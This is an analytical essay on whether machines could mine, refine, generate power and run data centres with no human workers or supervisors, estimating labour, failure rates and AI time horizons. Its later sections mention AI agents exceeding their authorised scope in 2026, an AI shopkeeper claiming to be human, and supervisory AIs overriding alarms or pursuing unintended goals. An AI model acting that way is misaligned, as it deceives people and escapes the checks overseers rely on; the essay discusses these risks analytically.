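Before automation, trains had to stop for drivers to change shifts. Rio Tinto says taking drivers to and from trains involved about 1.5 million kilometres of road travel a year. In 2012 the company budgeted $518 million to automate the railway and aimed to finish in 2015, but the railway wasn't fully driverless until 2019, and the cost rose to $940 million.

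People still have to deal with accidents on site. In May 2024 a loaded driverless train hit a line of stationary wagons near Karratha and derailed. Nobody was hurt, but crews had to clear the wreckage and repair the track. Rio Tinto's iron ore business still employs more than 10,000 people, because driving trucks and trains was only part of the work.

### Underground

Satellite signals don't reach underground, so machines there find their position by using lidar to compare the tunnel walls with a stored map. Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales, shows how far underground automation can go. It uses block caving, in which miners cut away the rock beneath an ore body and let the ore collapse under its own weight. The broken ore falls to fixed collection points, where loaders pick it up and take it to an underground crusher. The loaders repeat the same short trips for years,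 which makes them relatively easy to automate.

By 2015 the mine, which then produced roughly six million tonnes of ore a year, had automated its whole fleet of underground loaders. Each operator can supervise up to three loaders from a control room on the surface instead of driving one. In systems like this, the loader drives and empties itself, but the operator often takes over to fill the bucket. People must also stay out of the loaders' area. The machines stop if someone crosses the barrier, so even a small repair can interrupt production.

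Oversized rocks sometimes block a collection point, and a crew has to break them up with water or explosives. Collapses can be far more dangerous. In 1999, before the mine automated its loaders, a large mass of rock at Northparkes fell into an empty space and pushed out a blast of air that killed four people. In July 2025, tunnels collapsed at El Teniente, a Chilean copper mine that controls some of its equipment remotely, and six workers died. Fewer people underground would mean fewer deaths, but a mine without people would still need a way to inspect damaged tunnels, support the roof and decide when it was safe to restart.

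### What keeps people at the mine

Tyres alone create a lot of work. The largest mining trucks have six, each up to four metres high and weighing about five tonnes. If a tyre lasts 6,000 hours and a truck runs for 6,000 hours a year, a fleet of 100 trucks needs 600 new tyres a year, or almost 12 a week. Workers lift each tyre with a vehicle that has a gripping arm, but they usually remove and tighten the wheel nuts themselves.

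Roads need constant maintenance too. Rocks fall off trucks and cut tyres, rain washes away the surface, and traffic wears ruts into it. Graders smooth the road and water trucks keep the dust down. Komatsu now offers driverless water trucks, according to Canadian Mining Journal. Grading is harder to automate because the operator has to judge how much material to move and where to put it.

Crushers jam when rocks wedge together across the opening. An operator in a control room can often break the rocks with a remote-controlled hydraulic hammer. But if a steel tooth from an excavator bucket gets stuck in the crusher, workers may have to stop the machine and cut the tooth out.

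The rock also varies. Harder rock wears out drill bits and slows the mills, and clay sticks to truck beds and blocks chutes. Geologists and engineers keep changing the plan for where to dig, how much explosive to use and which ores to blend. Software can do more and more of that planning. Repairs are harder to automate because they happen outdoors, on damaged and often muddy machines, and are much less predictable than the maintenance that chipmakers hope to automate first.

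### Refineries between shutdowns

Metal refineries and chemical plants need few people to run them hour by hour, because most of the material moves through pipes or on conveyors. A large plant may have thousands of control loops. In each one, a sensor measures something such as temperature, and a controller compares the reading with a target and adjusts a valve or heater. Operators step in when an alarm sounds or conditions change.

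People still do some of the work in copper smelting and refining. A smelter melts the concentrated ore to separate copper from iron and sulphur, then casts the copper into plates about 99% pure. In the refinery, an electric current dissolves the plates over a week or two and deposits 99.99% pure copper on thin sheets. Automatic controllers regulate the current and the liquid around the plates, and cranes and robots handle the plates, but people look for plates that touch and cause short circuits. At the smelter, people also help drill open the furnace's outlet to drain the metal and plug it again with clay.

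AI can control some processes that ordinary control loops can't. In early 2022, an AI system ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The column separates liquids by their boiling points, using waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. The heat supply kept changing, so operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand. Yokogawa, the control-system maker that developed the AI, trained it on a simulation of the plant using reinforcement learning. Engineers checked its behaviour before connecting it to the real valves.

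The plant's operator, now called ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023. The two companies say it kept the product within specification and used 40% less steam than manual control. These are their own figures, and the AI controlled only one column in a much larger plant. Still, the system handled real changes in weather and heat supply for weeks, which is good evidence that AI can take over a job that needed an operator's judgement.

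AI systems at metal plants often leave the decision to a person. At Freeport-McMoRan's Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, a machine-learning model recommended settings for the concentrating plant, and operators chose whether to use them. McKinsey, which consulted on the project, reported that the plant processed about 5% more ore a day than in the previous quarter. Letting the software apply the settings itself would be fairly easy in a plant like this.

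Better control can't stop a plant from wearing out. Acid corrodes pipes, residue blocks heat exchangers, and molten metal wears away a furnace's brick lining. Operators can fix some of this while the plant is running, but every few years they have to shut it down, drain it and open it up. In 2023 Rio Tinto stopped its Kennecott smelter in Utah for months to rebuild it. A major shutdown of a large plant can involve well over a thousand contractors, including welders, scaffolders, electricians and bricklayers.

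A plant's normal headcount excludes most of this labour. Suppose 1,500 contractors work 60 hours a week for eight weeks. That comes to 720,000 hours, or 360 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. If the plant does this every four years, it needs the equivalent of 90 extra full-time workers.

Robots could in principle travel from plant to plant as contractors do now. If each did as much work as a person and moving took no time, 1,500 robots could service 26 such plants every four years. But they would have to cut out corroded pipe, weld in new sections and lay furnace bricks, and do it well enough for each plant to run safely until its next shutdown.

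## Can machines build and maintain their power plants and data centres?

Factories already make solar panels with very little human labour, and robots have begun to install them. Solar farms, wind turbines and data centres can run for long periods with nobody on site. But people still connect most of the cables, repair power lines and replace broken parts. Solar power probably suits a closed loop best, because panels need no fuel and have no moving parts.

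### From silicon to panel

Most solar panels start as polysilicon, though of a lower purity than chips need. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in the Chinese solar industry's roadmap, *中国光伏产业发展路线图（2024-2025 年）*, that Chinese plants made 70 tonnes of it per direct worker, not counting managers, in 2024. They expect 95 tonnes by 2030. A panel needs about 2 grams of silicon for each watt it can produce in full sunshine, according to *Photovoltaics Report* by Philipps and Warmuth (2025) for the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE. One worker's 70 tonnes is therefore enough for about 35 megawatts of panels.

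Some plants grow silicon in a stream of gas as small beads that machines can pour, so they no longer have to break up silicon rods. Liu and colleagues report that this method had 14.4% of the market in 2024. It uses less than half as much electricity as the rod method, but about three times as much steam.

Wafer makers then use much the same process as for chips, but slice the crystals only about 130 micrometres thick. To turn the wafers into solar cells, machines heat them in a gas that adds boron, coat them with thin films and print fine silver lines on them to collect the current. ITRPV (2026), an international roadmap for solar manufacturing, reports that a printer handles about 9,000 wafers an hour and a boron furnace about 6,000, so a production line needs three furnaces for every two printers. Each wafer makes a cell of about 8 watts, which means one printer running 8,000 hours a year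 could print cells for almost 600 megawatts of panels.

The last machines connect the cells, seal them behind glass and add a frame. LONGi's *Smart Manufacturing and Digitalization* claims the Chinese company's Jiaxing plant finishes a panel every 16 seconds, but doesn't say how many people work there.

First Solar, an American manufacturer, opened a factory in Louisiana in 2025 and expected to employ 826 people there by the end of that year. The planned output is 3.5 gigawatts of panels a year, which would be 4.2 megawatts per employee, or about a quarter of an hour of labour for a 550-watt panel. The factory uses AI to detect defects, and technicians adjust the machines. Its thin-film panels are easier to make than silicon ones because machines deposit the light-absorbing material straight onto glass.

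At the same output per employee, 165,000 people, not counting suppliers' workers, could have made all of the roughly 698 gigawatts of panels installed worldwide in 2025, according to the installation total in IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026). Philipps and Warmuth report that a typical silicon panel is, by weight, about two thirds glass, one eighth aluminium frame and less than 3% silicon. A closed loop would therefore need glassworks and aluminium smelters as much as cell factories.

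### Putting panels in a field

To build a solar farm, workers drive steel posts into the ground, fix rails to them and mount the panels on the rails. Electricians then wire the panels to inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current the grid uses.

Mounting panels is the easiest of these jobs to automate because it is so repetitive. A crew places 250 to 300 panels a day, each weighing about 36 kilograms, often in desert heat, according to The Robot Report. Maximo, a robot developed by the American power company AES, takes each panel out of its box, places it on the rail and attaches it. A tractor had to tow an early version along the row.

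In March 2026 Maximo finished installing 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield, AES's solar project in California. The project started with one robot and ended with four, according to PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026). Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that the robots placed more than one panel a minute, and that crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly twice the usual rate. If both figures come from the same shifts, each robot worked with two or three people. AES owns the site and developed the robot, so these figures aren't independent.

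The project was also three months late, a short delay for a construction robot. Maximo had installed only about 10 megawatts by August 2024, when AES expected to reach 100 by the end of 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *More Solar Power 2x Faster With Maximo Robots* (2026).

Several other companies automate different parts of the job. EE Power's *Portable Factories Automate Large Solar Installations* describes a system from the start-up Charge Robotics, and the International Federation of Robotics' *Revolutionizing Solar Farm Construction* describes one from the Italian robot maker Comau.

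| System | What the machines do | Reported scale | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximo | Unpack, place and attach panels | 100 MW at one site | Work beside each robot; posts, rails and wiring |
| Leapting | Lift and place panels | Almost 10,000 panels at a 350 MW farm in Australia | Fasten panels, connect cables |
| Terabase | Assemble panels and rails in a field factory and carry them to the row | 17 MW of a 225 MW farm in Arizona | Staff the assembly line, connect cables |
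| Charge Robotics | Assemble sections in a portable factory and place them | Not given | Drive the posts |
| Comau Hyperflex | Assemble and install rails, beams and panels | Trial with the power company EDP | Not given |
| Built Robotics | Drive posts | Up to 300 posts a day with two people (company claim) | Load posts, supervise |

EE Power says driving the posts is the only manual installation step in Charge's system. Since Built's machine drives posts, the two together could in principle do nearly all the heavy work. People would probably still have to connect the finished sections to the inverters, and cables are as hard for robots to handle here as in car factories.

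Only about 10,000 robots would be needed to place as many solar panels as were installed in 2025. If each panel produced 600 watts, that year's installations would come to about 1.2 billion panels, and a robot that placed one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would place 120,000. Many of the panels installed in 2025 went onto roofs, however, where these robots can't work.

Employment figures also suggest that building solar farms takes less labour than it used to. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted 2.3% more renewable energy jobs in 2024, while total capacity grew by 15%, according to PV Tech's *Solar dominated renewables workforce in 2024*. The agency gives automation and larger projects as two of the reasons.

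### Dust, faults and old panels

A solar farm needs little day-to-day attention. In deserts, where dust can cut output within weeks, robots already brush the panels clean at night without water. Drones with thermal cameras can find overheating cells, but a technician usually replaces the panel. Inverters fail more often than panels and commonly last only 10 to 15 years. Technicians also repair cables and cut back plants that shade the panels.

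These small jobs add up across a whole country. In 2024, the European Union had about 66,000 people operating and maintaining solar power, compared with 40,000 making equipment (PV Tech, *EU to lose 5% of solar workforce in 2025*). It had about 251 gigawatts of solar capacity, or 3.8 megawatts per maintenance worker. At that ratio, the world's almost 3 terawatts would need over 750,000 people, more than four times as many as it would take to make a year's panels at First Solar's rate. Large solar farms need far fewer people per megawatt than Europe's millions of rooftops, so a closed loop should need much less labour. Even so, automating the panel factory would not necessarily remove most of the labour.

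Panels also wear out. If they last 20 years, a fleet of 3 terawatts needs 150 gigawatts of new panels a year to stay the same size. That is about a fifth of what the world installed in 2025.

### How soon does a panel repay its energy?

A power source contributes to energy closure only if it generates more energy than it takes to build and maintain. Its energy payback time is the energy used to make it divided by the energy it generates in a year. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives a payback time for solar systems of now about one year, depending on location. The 2025 edition gives 1.1 years for northern Europe and 0.9 years for the sunnier south.

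In their 2025 comparison, Philipps and Warmuth count each kilowatt-hour from a solar panel as 2.9 kilowatt-hours of fuel, because they assume that an ordinary power system turns 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity. The energy payback time would be longer if electricity had to replace the heat from coal and gas one for one, which would affect how fast an all-electric loop could grow.

Silicon accounts for less of the energy used to make solar panels than people often assume. One kilowatt of panels contains about 2 kilograms of silicon. By the roadmap's figures for China, making that much polysilicon takes 109 kilowatt-hours, and pulling the crystals takes another 45. In a sunny place, the panels would generate that total in about five weeks.

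If all of the panels' output goes into making more panels and payback takes T years, capacity grows at a rate of 1/T per year and doubles in 0.69T years. With a one-year payback, it doubles in a little over eight months. This is the limit set by energy alone, and a real loop would need most of its electricity for other things. The table assumes a one-year payback, and its last column also assumes that 5% of panels wear out each year.

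| Share of output used to make panels | Doubling time, no wear | Doubling time, with wear |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 13.9 years |

Construction time slows growth too. If six months pass between using the energy and switching on the new panels, the eight-month doubling time becomes about a year.

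One kilowatt of panels in a sunny place generates about 4 kilowatt-hours a day, so a 2-kilowatt-hour battery could save half of that for the night. Jens Peters and colleagues reviewed studies of lithium-ion batteries in 2017 and found that making one took an average of 328 times the energy it could store. If that energy is counted in the same way as for the panels, the battery would add only about 15% to the payback time. Some energy would also be lost each time the battery was charged, and the battery would need replacing before the panels. Long cloudy periods are a bigger problem, since storing a week's electricity would take 14 times as much battery capacity.

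Power lines and factories add to the total. First Solar's Louisiana factory cost $1.1 billion, about the value of two and a half years of its output at the 2024 world average panel price. Cost is only a rough guide to energy, and Chinese factories are much cheaper. But a loop that doubled its panel production every year would also have to double its factories every year, and payback figures for panels leave out most of the energy needed to build them.

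Demand, money and grid connections have so far limited the growth of solar power more than the energy needed to make panels. The world's solar capacity has grown by about 27% a year, doubling every 2.9 years. If panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, making 698 gigawatts of panels took about a third of the energy that the panels installed before 2025 could generate in a year.

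### Wind, gas and nuclear power

Other power sources could supply electricity at night, but they are harder to maintain.

| Source | Normal running | Main repair work | What would stop it if people left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | Automatic | Replace inverters, fix cables | Dust and failed inverters, gradually |
| Wind | Automatic, with remote monitoring | Service parts at the top of the tower | Faults that need a visit |
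| Gas | A few operators per shift | Take the turbine apart every few years | Loss of fuel, or a serious fault |
| Nuclear | Operators on duty at all times | Refuel and inspect every 18 to 24 months | A fault that shuts the reactor down |

Wind turbines automatically turn to face the wind and shut down in storms. But the United States still has roughly 13,000 technicians to maintain its over 70,000 turbines, or one for every five or six. Robots that hang from ropes can clean and repair blades, usually with technicians in control. Replacing a gearbox takes a large crane and calm weather.

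A big gas plant may have only about 30 permanent staff, but overhauling it and making its spare parts are hard to automate. The hottest blades in a gas turbine are often single crystals of nickel alloy with tiny cooling channels inside, and only a few companies make them. The plant also depends on gas wells, pipelines and compressors, which need their own maintenance.

Nuclear plants need the most people. An American plant typically employs 500 to 800, and refuelling can bring in about a thousand contractors. Many of the permanent staff work in security and safety, so a closed loop with no people to protect might need fewer. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so pumps have to keep cooling it. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out power to the cooling pumps, and three reactors melted down.

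All of this favours solar power and batteries. They need a lot of equipment, but it consists of many similar units, and the rest keep working when one fails.

### Keeping the grid running

Protective switches on the grid can disconnect a damaged line within a fraction of a second, and many can reconnect it automatically if the fault was brief, such as a branch brushing a wire. If a branch has broken the wire, a crew has to find the place, clear the tree and put up a new wire. Drones now do much of the inspection, and Chinese grid companies use robots for some repairs on live wires. But after Hurricane Ian hit Florida in 2022, more than 40,000 workers from across the United States helped restore power. They had to drive around floods and decide what to repair first, and they rarely found two poles damaged in the same way.

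Large transformers are hard to manufacture. They change the voltage between power plants, long-distance lines and cities, and the biggest weigh several hundred tonnes. Factories build them to order. Workers wind copper around a steel core, largely by hand, insulate it with paper, dry it in a vacuum and fill the tank with oil. Buyers often wait two to four years. Transformers can last 40 years, so a closed loop could run for a long time on existing ones, but it couldn't expand quickly without automating their manufacture or switching to smaller standard designs.

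Restarting a grid after a total blackout, called a black start, is difficult because most power plants need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. Operators first start a plant that can start without outside power, often a hydroelectric one, and use it to energise a line to the next plant. They then connect customers in small groups, because adding too many at once lowers the frequency and can make the grid collapse again.

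On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Operators restored nearly all of it by early the next morning, using hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco. Software could probably plan most of a restart like this. But during a blackout, substations (where lines meet and voltages change) rely on batteries to work their switches, and these may last only several hours before people have to go to the site. A closed loop could reduce this risk by dividing its power supply into small grids, each with solar panels and batteries that can restart without outside help.

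### Building a data centre

A data centre is a large building full of power and cooling equipment, so building one takes many of the same trades as building a power plant. In 2025, over 6,000 people were working on OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. Electricians are especially important because every rack of servers needs power from two or more routes and every connection has to pass tests.

Robots do a few of the repetitive construction jobs, such as printing floor plans onto concrete and drilling holes in ceilings. Builders also order power and cooling units that factories have already assembled and tested. This makes automation easier because it moves wiring from the construction site to a production line. Crews still unload, position and connect the units.

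### How long could it run if nobody came?

In 2024 Meta published unusually detailed figures on failures during 54 days of training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. The training stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these interruptions and faults in their memory caused another 72, a combined rate equivalent to about 9% of the GPUs failing each year. Only three interruptions required significant manual work, because software could move the job to healthy servers, but technicians still had to deal with the broken hardware afterwards.

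If nobody replaced anything and each such fault permanently disabled one GPU, half the GPUs would still work after about seven and a half years. But if each fault disabled the whole server of eight GPUs, half the servers would be gone in less than a year. Many faults clear after a restart, so the servers could last longer, as long as the power, cooling and network kept working.

From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft tested an unattended data centre by leaving 855 servers on the seabed off Scotland in a sealed steel cylinder filled with nitrogen. Six of the 855 failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a similar group on land. Microsoft thought that the dry nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things had helped. These were ordinary servers, which run much cooler than today's AI hardware, and a cable from the shore supplied their power. The test still shows that a well-sealed data centre can run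 for years without repairs.

Robots that replace failed parts could keep a data centre running longer. Robots have moved tapes in storage libraries for decades, and the Chinese company Alibaba has used a wheeled robot to replace failed hard drives. Drives are easy to replace because they are light and slide out from the front. An AI server may be heavy and have cooling hoses and dozens of cables, although newer designs that slide into connectors at the back of the rack should be easier. Even with such robots, the site would run only until it ran out of spare parts.

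A normal data centre would stop much sooner, because its electricity comes from a grid that people operate. When the grid fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Many sites store only enough fuel for one to three days. A site with its own solar panels and enough batteries could keep running without the grid or diesel, and might last a year or more while its computing power slowly declined.

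## What would it take to run without human supervision?

Driverless trucks, unattended machine shops and sealed data centres can run for long periods with nobody on site, but people still monitor them remotely or wait on call. A closed loop would have to do without those people too. Their work will probably be among the last to be automated, because it consists of whatever the existing automation can't handle.

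### What supervisors do

Suppose a pump under a fab starts to run hot and a sensor sets off an alarm. An engineer works out whether the cause is a worn bearing, a blocked filter or a faulty sensor. A technician then fits the last spare bearing, so somebody has to order more. Meanwhile, a planner moves wafers to other tools before they spoil, and a manager decides whether it is safe to restart. If a power station needs the same kind of bearing, someone has to choose which site gets the next delivery.

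| Job | What a machine system would need | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing faults | Sensors on anything that can fail, and a record of normal readings | The sensor itself has failed |
| Diagnosing new faults | A model of how the plant works, and safe ways to test possible causes | Two faults hide each other |
| Repairing | Robots that can reach the part, spares, tools and a test of the result | The repair robot is what broke |
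| Ordering parts | Accurate stock records and forecasts of wear | Nobody makes the part any more |
| Rescheduling | An up-to-date plan for every machine, and the cost of each delay | The delay spreads to other sites |
| Approving risky actions | An estimate of what could go wrong, and an independent check | Restarting after an unexplained fault |
| Settling conflicts between sites | Shared priorities and a way to enforce decisions | Two sites need the same transformer |

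Control systems have detected faults for decades, but new faults are harder to diagnose because the system has no stored response. It has to guess the cause and test the guess, which can do further damage. The loop would also need a rule for which site takes priority when sites' needs conflict, since the AI at each site may be right about what its own site needs.

Some of this work is preparing for future problems. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population would probably have to adapt to pollution and heating from its own factories, and might have to protect itself against geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

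### How many people would a million robots need?

For help that people can give remotely, the number on duty is:

people on duty = robots × hours per intervention / hours between interventions

A million robots that each need help once per 1,000 hours require 1,000 interventions an hour. If each intervention takes one person 15 minutes, 250 people have to be on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, and one employee covers about 35 of them after holidays, illness and training, so each of the 250 positions needs 4.8 employees, or 1,200 in total.

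The number of staff needed depends heavily on the failure rate. At one intervention per robot per day, it rises to about 50,000. At the packing robots' 96.4% autonomy, it would be even higher if a person was in control for the other 3.6% of the time.

| A million robots | People on duty | Staff over all shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote help once per 1,000 hours | 250 | 1,200 |
| Remote help once a day | 10,400 | 50,000 |
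| A person in control 3.6% of the time | 36,000 | 173,000 |
| Help on site once per 1,000 hours, with four hours' travel each time | 4,250 | 20,400 |
| One person always present at each of 10,000 sites | 10,000 | 48,000 |

The last two rows show why distant sites are expensive. A site with 100 robots needs help about once every ten hours, and a person stationed there would be busy only 2.5% of the time. Without that person, a robot that needs help has to wait for somebody to arrive.

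These figures also assume that the robots fail independently. If they do, the number needing help at any moment stays close to 250, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 300 people on duty would nearly always be enough.

Robots that share software, a power supply or a design fault can all fail at once. If an update stops 1% of the million robots and each needs the usual 15 minutes of help, that adds 2,500 hours of work. If 250 of the 300 people are busy with ordinary faults, the other 50 need 50 hours to clear the backlog. Meanwhile, other robots will probably stop for lack of parts.

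Waymo's driverless taxis could cross a junction with no working traffic lights, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe. When a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars asked at once that some had to wait, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many stayed down until somebody went to each one and removed the faulty file.

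AI systems could solve the staffing problem by replacing the remote staff, since a company could run more copies during a surge. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the supervising AI misreads a fault at one site, it will probably misread the same fault at every other site. A loop might therefore need supervisors built on different models, even if some were less capable than the best one.

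### Shops run by AI

Running a small shop is a cheap test of whether an AI can order stock, set prices and deal with suppliers over weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of one in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money. Employees talked the AI into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, according to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase.

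The shop made a profit in that phase. According to The Decoder, this was due to newer models, better software and more bureaucracy, but the AI could still be manipulated and make legal errors. Bureaucracy should suit a closed loop quite well, because factories already run on written procedures. But supervisors handle the situations that nobody expected when writing those procedures.

Andon Labs, the AI testing company that partnered with Anthropic on the experiment, then opened a real shop in San Francisco. An agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna ordered poorly, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests. *When an AI agent opens a new store* puts revenue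 at only $2,000 at the time. In that article, Backlund of Andon Labs says Luna can do each task individually but may lack some "strategic element".

The company's café in Stockholm had stranger problems. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

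These mistakes are funny, but similar ones could happen in a factory. Mona failed to match the order to the kitchen's equipment, though the eggs themselves were fine. People there caught the mistake, but at an unstaffed site a robot might have put the eggs in the oven.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* is closer to the problem of conflicts between sites. AI agents offered participants' goods for sale, bargained and closed deals without asking the participants for approval. So agents can reach agreements by themselves, at least about small purchases. But bargaining would be a bad way to allocate a scarce transformer if the site that could offer the most for it wasn't the one whose failure would do the most harm.

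All of these experiments came before the strongest models of late 2026, and small shops often fail under human managers too. The results are weak evidence about what the newest models could do, but they show how an agent can be competent at each task and still run the business badly.

### How long a job can an AI finish?

METR has the best-known measure of how much work an AI can do alone. METR gives models software tasks and compares the results with how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

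The horizon has grown very quickly, but estimates at the long end are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5.3 hours, with a range of about 2.8 to 12. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other times. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66. Ajeya Cotra had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this guess already felt much too conservative.

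METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The models did much worse at tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026).

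A supervisor who succeeds half the time is not much use, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. If the first figure is exactly 16, then making tasks four times shorter raised the odds of success fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1. Continuing that pattern to shorter tasks gives:

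chance of failure = task length / (task length + 16 hours)

On this formula, the model would fail 1.5% of 15-minute jobs. If it took over the 1,000 interventions an hour that the million robots need, it would get about 15 wrong, and four people could handle those instead of the 250 needed for all 1,000. That assumes the model can detect its failures and flag them for a person. It would reach a 99.9% success rate only on jobs of about a minute. The formula extrapolates far beyond METR's data, so these numbers are rough.

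They are probably also too optimistic because the tasks were easier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own researchers on several ways this was true of their original tasks. A computer could score every task automatically, no task involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few punished mistakes. A supervisor's job is harder in all four ways.

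Results from real work look much worse. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the companies' own data to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. At OpenAI's rate, an AI would fail about 200 of the 1,000 interventions an hour, so 50 people would still have to be on duty.

Naam calculates that a projection of METR's chart gives a horizon 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference, the top of that range, would leave a gap of about threefold. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over to AI, and they may now be handing over harder ones. Naam is right that the benchmark overstates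 what AI can do at work, but the gap is probably smaller than 33-fold.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### What AI researchers still decide

AI companies have automated their own research further than most industries have automated comparable work, and they have started to publish figures. In its November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The company warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate.

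AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Watching a process for trouble seems to be much easier for an AI than setting one up, which fits the order of difficulty among factory jobs.

People also still come up with most of the ideas. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One said his idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their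 advantage for long.

In September, OpenAI said its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They also spend a lot of time checking agents' work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

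The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It estimated that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and concluded that AI now caused most of the acceleration. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure comes from interviews and informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People still controlled the research, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

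Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind AI's share of it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on AI's share, which is the question that matters most. Even if METR is right, faster research with people in charge is different from research that could continue without them, though it does make such research more likely soon.

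### Mistakes that can't be undone

Most failed interventions would only waste time, as when a robot drops a part and tries again. But some would destroy a machine that takes years to replace, or kill somebody nearby, so an average success rate is a poor measure of whether it is safe to let an AI take charge.

A thousand interventions an hour is about 8.8 million a year. If one in 1,000 involves a dangerous action, such as restarting a furnace or reconnecting a power line, the supervisor makes about 8,800 dangerous decisions a year. A supervisor that got 99.9% of them right would still make about nine mistakes. If the loop has only one factory that makes a vital part, one of those mistakes could stop the loop's growth for years.

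A supervisor also needs the authority to unlock doors, override alarms, spend money and shut down equipment. An AI with that authority can do a lot of harm if it misunderstands its instructions or pursues a goal that its owners didn't intend. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026.

Engineers can limit the damage an AI can do by giving it more freedom over actions that it can reverse. It might reroute a truck on its own, but need a second system's approval to open a valve. Mechanical safety devices can also prevent some accidents whatever the software does. For example, a pressure relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. A closed loop would need many such devices, and robots to test them.

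Requiring a person's approval helps less than it seems to. Someone who has approved 500 correct requests in a row may not look closely at the next one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators the hardest cases while taking away the everyday practice they need to handle them.

### When the law requires a person

Some jobs would still legally require people even if machines could do them. American regulations have long required nuclear power plants to have a licensed senior operator in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and another licensed operator at the controls. However good the software became, plants would still need these operators unless the regulator changed the rule or granted an exemption.

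The rule for American surface metal mines is looser. Whenever people are working at the mine, a "competent person" has to be there to take charge in an emergency. The rule is worded to protect workers, so it wouldn't require anyone to be at an empty mine. If even one maintenance worker were on site, the mine would need someone in charge, but the same person might be able to do both jobs.

These laws would not affect Cotra's test, since nobody would be left to enforce them if every human died. But they make it hard to collect the evidence that would justify changing them, because no company can run a large reactor for years without operators while the law requires operators to be there.

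## How fast could a closed loop grow?

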